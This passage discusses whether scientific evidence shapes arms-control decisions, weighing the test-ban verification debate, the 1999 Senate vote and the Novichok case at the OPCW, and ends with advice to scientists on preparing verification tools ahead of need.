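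Sceptics reply that governments decide on political grounds and then look for technical reasons. In 1982 the Reagan administration declined to resume talks on a complete test ban, citing problems with verification. The same year the seismologists Lynn Sykes and Jack Evernden argued in *Scientific American* that a suitable network could monitor tests down to about one kiloton. The US Senate rejected the finished treaty in 1999, again partly over verification. National Academies panels reported in 2002 and 2012 that many of the technical concerns were manageable and that monitoring had improved, but the United States still did not ratify. Better monitoring should have won the treaty more votes if verification had been the main obstacle.

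This evidence is strong but incomplete. Some senators also worried about keeping old American warheads reliable without tests, and someone could reasonably accept a seismologist's figures but still consider a hidden one-kiloton test too dangerous. The Novichok case also counts against the sceptics' view, because Russia changed its proposal after a technical evaluation went against part of it. Governments seem more willing to follow scientists on the content of a decision than on whether to make one.

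Forman (2017), who then worked at the OPCW, takes a position between the two and describes science as only one of many things policymakers have to consider. He also says science and disarmament are often at odds, because one official may see a threat in a discovery that another sees as an opportunity.

The two views lead to different advice for scientists. If evidence can persuade governments, it makes sense to publish findings quickly and argue for them. If governments act for other reasons, scientists should prepare definitions, measurements and tested equipment well before anyone asks for them, as the seismologists did. This preparation is useful in either case, but it needs funding during years when no decision is expected. Sweden and other governments paid for it in the 1970s and 1980s.
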